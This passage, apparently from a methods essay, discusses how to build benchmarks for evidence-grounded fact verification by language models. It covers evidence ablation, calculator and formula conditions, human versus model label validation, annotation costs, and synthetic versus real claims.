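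Deleting evidence can leave clues about which sets are incomplete. Chen, Hua and Xiao measured how often a simple cue ranks the complete evidence above the incomplete evidence, where guessing would score 0.5. On one dataset, the number of passages alone scored 0.891, because the incomplete sets tended to have fewer.

Replacing the missing passage with an irrelevant one keeps the number of passages the same, but the replacement may share fewer words with the question. On items from HotpotQA, a measure of shared words scored 0.941 at telling the two versions apart. Adding the same 20 passages to both versions reduced that score to 0.510, but a classifier that saw only the passages still scored 0.743. Benchmark makers should therefore test for such cues after building the pairs, because matching may not remove them.

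*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested existing verifiers by removing the sentences they had cited and asking for a new verdict. The last column below shows how much of each verifier's original accuracy was lost on FEVER. Ideally all of it would be, because the correct verdict should become "not enough information" once the cited sentences are gone.

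| Verifier | Accuracy before deletion | Share of accuracy lost after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on complete evidence | 96.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on incomplete evidence | 95.7% | 99.1% |

The two trained verifiers have nearly the same accuracy on the original items but behave very differently when the evidence is removed. Part of the reason is that the researchers excluded FEVER claims labeled "not enough information", so the verifier trained only on complete evidence had no training examples where that was the right answer.

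Keeping the original verdict after the deletion isn't always a mistake. FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to settle a claim, but not necessarily every sentence that could settle it. Another sentence may still support the claim, or the verifier may have cited the wrong sentence. People therefore need to reread the remaining text before a benchmark assigns the new label. *XL-DocBench* follows its automatic check with human review.

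### Calculation with and without a calculator

Checking the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes requires finding the running times, deciding to add them, and doing the addition. A calculator helps only with the last step. A benchmark could therefore test models on the same claims without help, with a calculator, and with the expression (here, 178 + 179 + 201) already written out. The improvement from the calculator would measure arithmetic, and the further improvement from the expression would measure choosing the figures and the operation.

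A published result shows why both comparisons matter. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), a system's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 69.5% when it lost its calculation tools. The tools were ready-made medical calculators that probably contained the formulas, so we can't attribute the whole drop to arithmetic.

*TPS-CalcBench* (2026), which tests engineering calculations for heat shields, measured the effects of a calculator and a formula sheet separately. The calculator raised the scores of two strong models by only 2.1 and 2.7 points. The formula sheet raised the stronger model's score by 2.3 points and the weaker model's by 5.0. Most of the two models' errors came from choosing the wrong formula.

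Arithmetic can still be the main problem when there are many steps. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) compared training on solutions in ordinary language with training on solutions in computer code. With solutions in ordinary language, accuracy fell from 69% on problems with two operations to 11% on problems with six. When a computer ran the code, accuracy never fell below 86%. A benchmark should therefore record the number of operations in each item.

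Bean and colleagues point out that exams without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that does well on them may do worse when the numbers are awkward.

*Evidence First, Arithmetic Second* (2026) recommends that researchers check whether the verifier had the right passage before they blame its arithmetic. The recommendation followed a competition in which a system for document calculations reached 8.61% accuracy. An experimental version that read page images returned evidence for 22 of 100 documents. Measuring accuracy only on the answers it gave would have hidden this problem.

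*VeriFin* (2026), a system for checking financial claims, specifies the measure, the period, the unit, the figures and the calculation separately. If a benchmark recorded the same details, it could show whether a verifier had used the wrong year or added incorrectly.

### Ratings and labels that don't depend on models

Before any verifier is tested, several people should independently rate what each claim requires. They would record the smallest set of passages that settles the claim, the number of calculations, and any outside knowledge a reader needs. They shouldn't see a model's verdict or explanation, because either could influence how they think the claim has to be checked. Zhou and colleagues' demand scales would be a good starting point, with a new scale added for combining passages.

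People should also check the final labels. Using language models for this is cheaper, but it can make a benchmark easier for language models. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied tests in which a model must choose the more acceptable of two sentences. On the English test, three language models each chose the same sentence as the majority of human judges in about 94% to 95% of the pairs. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose official label people rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%.

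The models tended to make mistakes on harder pairs. Among pairs whose labels people supported, other language models scored 18.9 points lower on those that the main automatic filter flagged as doubtful than on those it accepted. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the tested models' scores by 5.6 points. Judging whether sentences are acceptable is a different task from verification, but a model filtering two-passage claims could likewise remove some as "doubtful" because it couldn't solve them.

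### Costs and objections

The human work would cost the most. The crossed design needs 800 claims to put 400 in each cell, since each claim appears in two conditions. If three people each spent five minutes on every claim, the ratings alone would take 200 hours. Detecting a small interaction would require 1,100 claims of each kind, which would take 550 hours to rate. Running the models can also get expensive if they have to search. In Sánchez's test, 123 attempts cost $36 to $99 per model with the whole folder and $6 to $38 with only the needed documents.

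Claims written to fit a design may also not resemble real ones. Xia's results show how much this can matter. The table shows scores averaged over three models. Each score measures how closely a model's answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evidence supplied | Synthetic questions | Questions from HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Needed passages only | 0.96 | 0.78 |
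| A few passages found by keyword search | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Full text | 0.53 | 0.70 |

The models did far better with a few retrieved passages than with the full text on the synthetic questions, but they did better with the full text on the HotpotQA questions. Testing only synthetic questions would have led to the wrong conclusion about the HotpotQA ones. A benchmark should therefore include claims from real model outputs in every cell where enough are available, and report results for invented claims separately.

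Invented errors also become less useful once developers train on them. According to *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), models have trouble with claims with altered numbers, but training on such alterations substantially reduces the problem. A high score after such training might show only that the verifier had learned to recognize that kind of edit.

The skills may not separate cleanly either. A verifier has to learn from one passage that Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite* before it can search for his year of birth, so finding the second passage requires some reasoning. Supplying both passages removes that reasoning along with the search. It also reveals that both passages matter, although adding a few related but unnecessary passages would hide this. The design still measures how supplying the passages affects performance, but its "cost of finding" shouldn't be read as the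 effect of a single, independent skill.

Isolated sentences can be harder to understand than longer extracts. In Xia's synthetic test, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.90 with only the needed passages but 0.98 with the retrieved passages, which could include some of the surrounding text. Benchmark makers who isolate sentences should replace words such as "he" and "the company" with the names they refer to.

Harder claims are often more ambiguous, so a low score on two-passage claims may partly reflect doubtful labels. Discarding every disputed claim would also remove many of the hard ones. It would be better to report results with and without the disputed claims, and to have people who didn't write or label the claims attempt each cell. In *DocHop-QA* (2025), which asks questions about several scientific documents, a model given only the relevant extracts scored 48.5 out of 100. People given the full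 documents scored 58.6, so the model was only about 10 points below them.

A benchmark meant to predict performance in ordinary use should perhaps stay mostly easy. Direct statements in the cited pages settled about 95% of the supported claims in Google's search summaries. If 95% of claims need one passage and 5% need two, the invented verifier would be right about 87% of the time with full documents. Raising its accuracy on two-passage claims from 66% to 86% would raise its overall accuracy by only one point. For research reports in which half the claims need two passages, the same improvement would raise overall accuracy from 77% to 87%. Publishing the accuracy for each cell would let users calculate overall accuracy for their own mix of claims.
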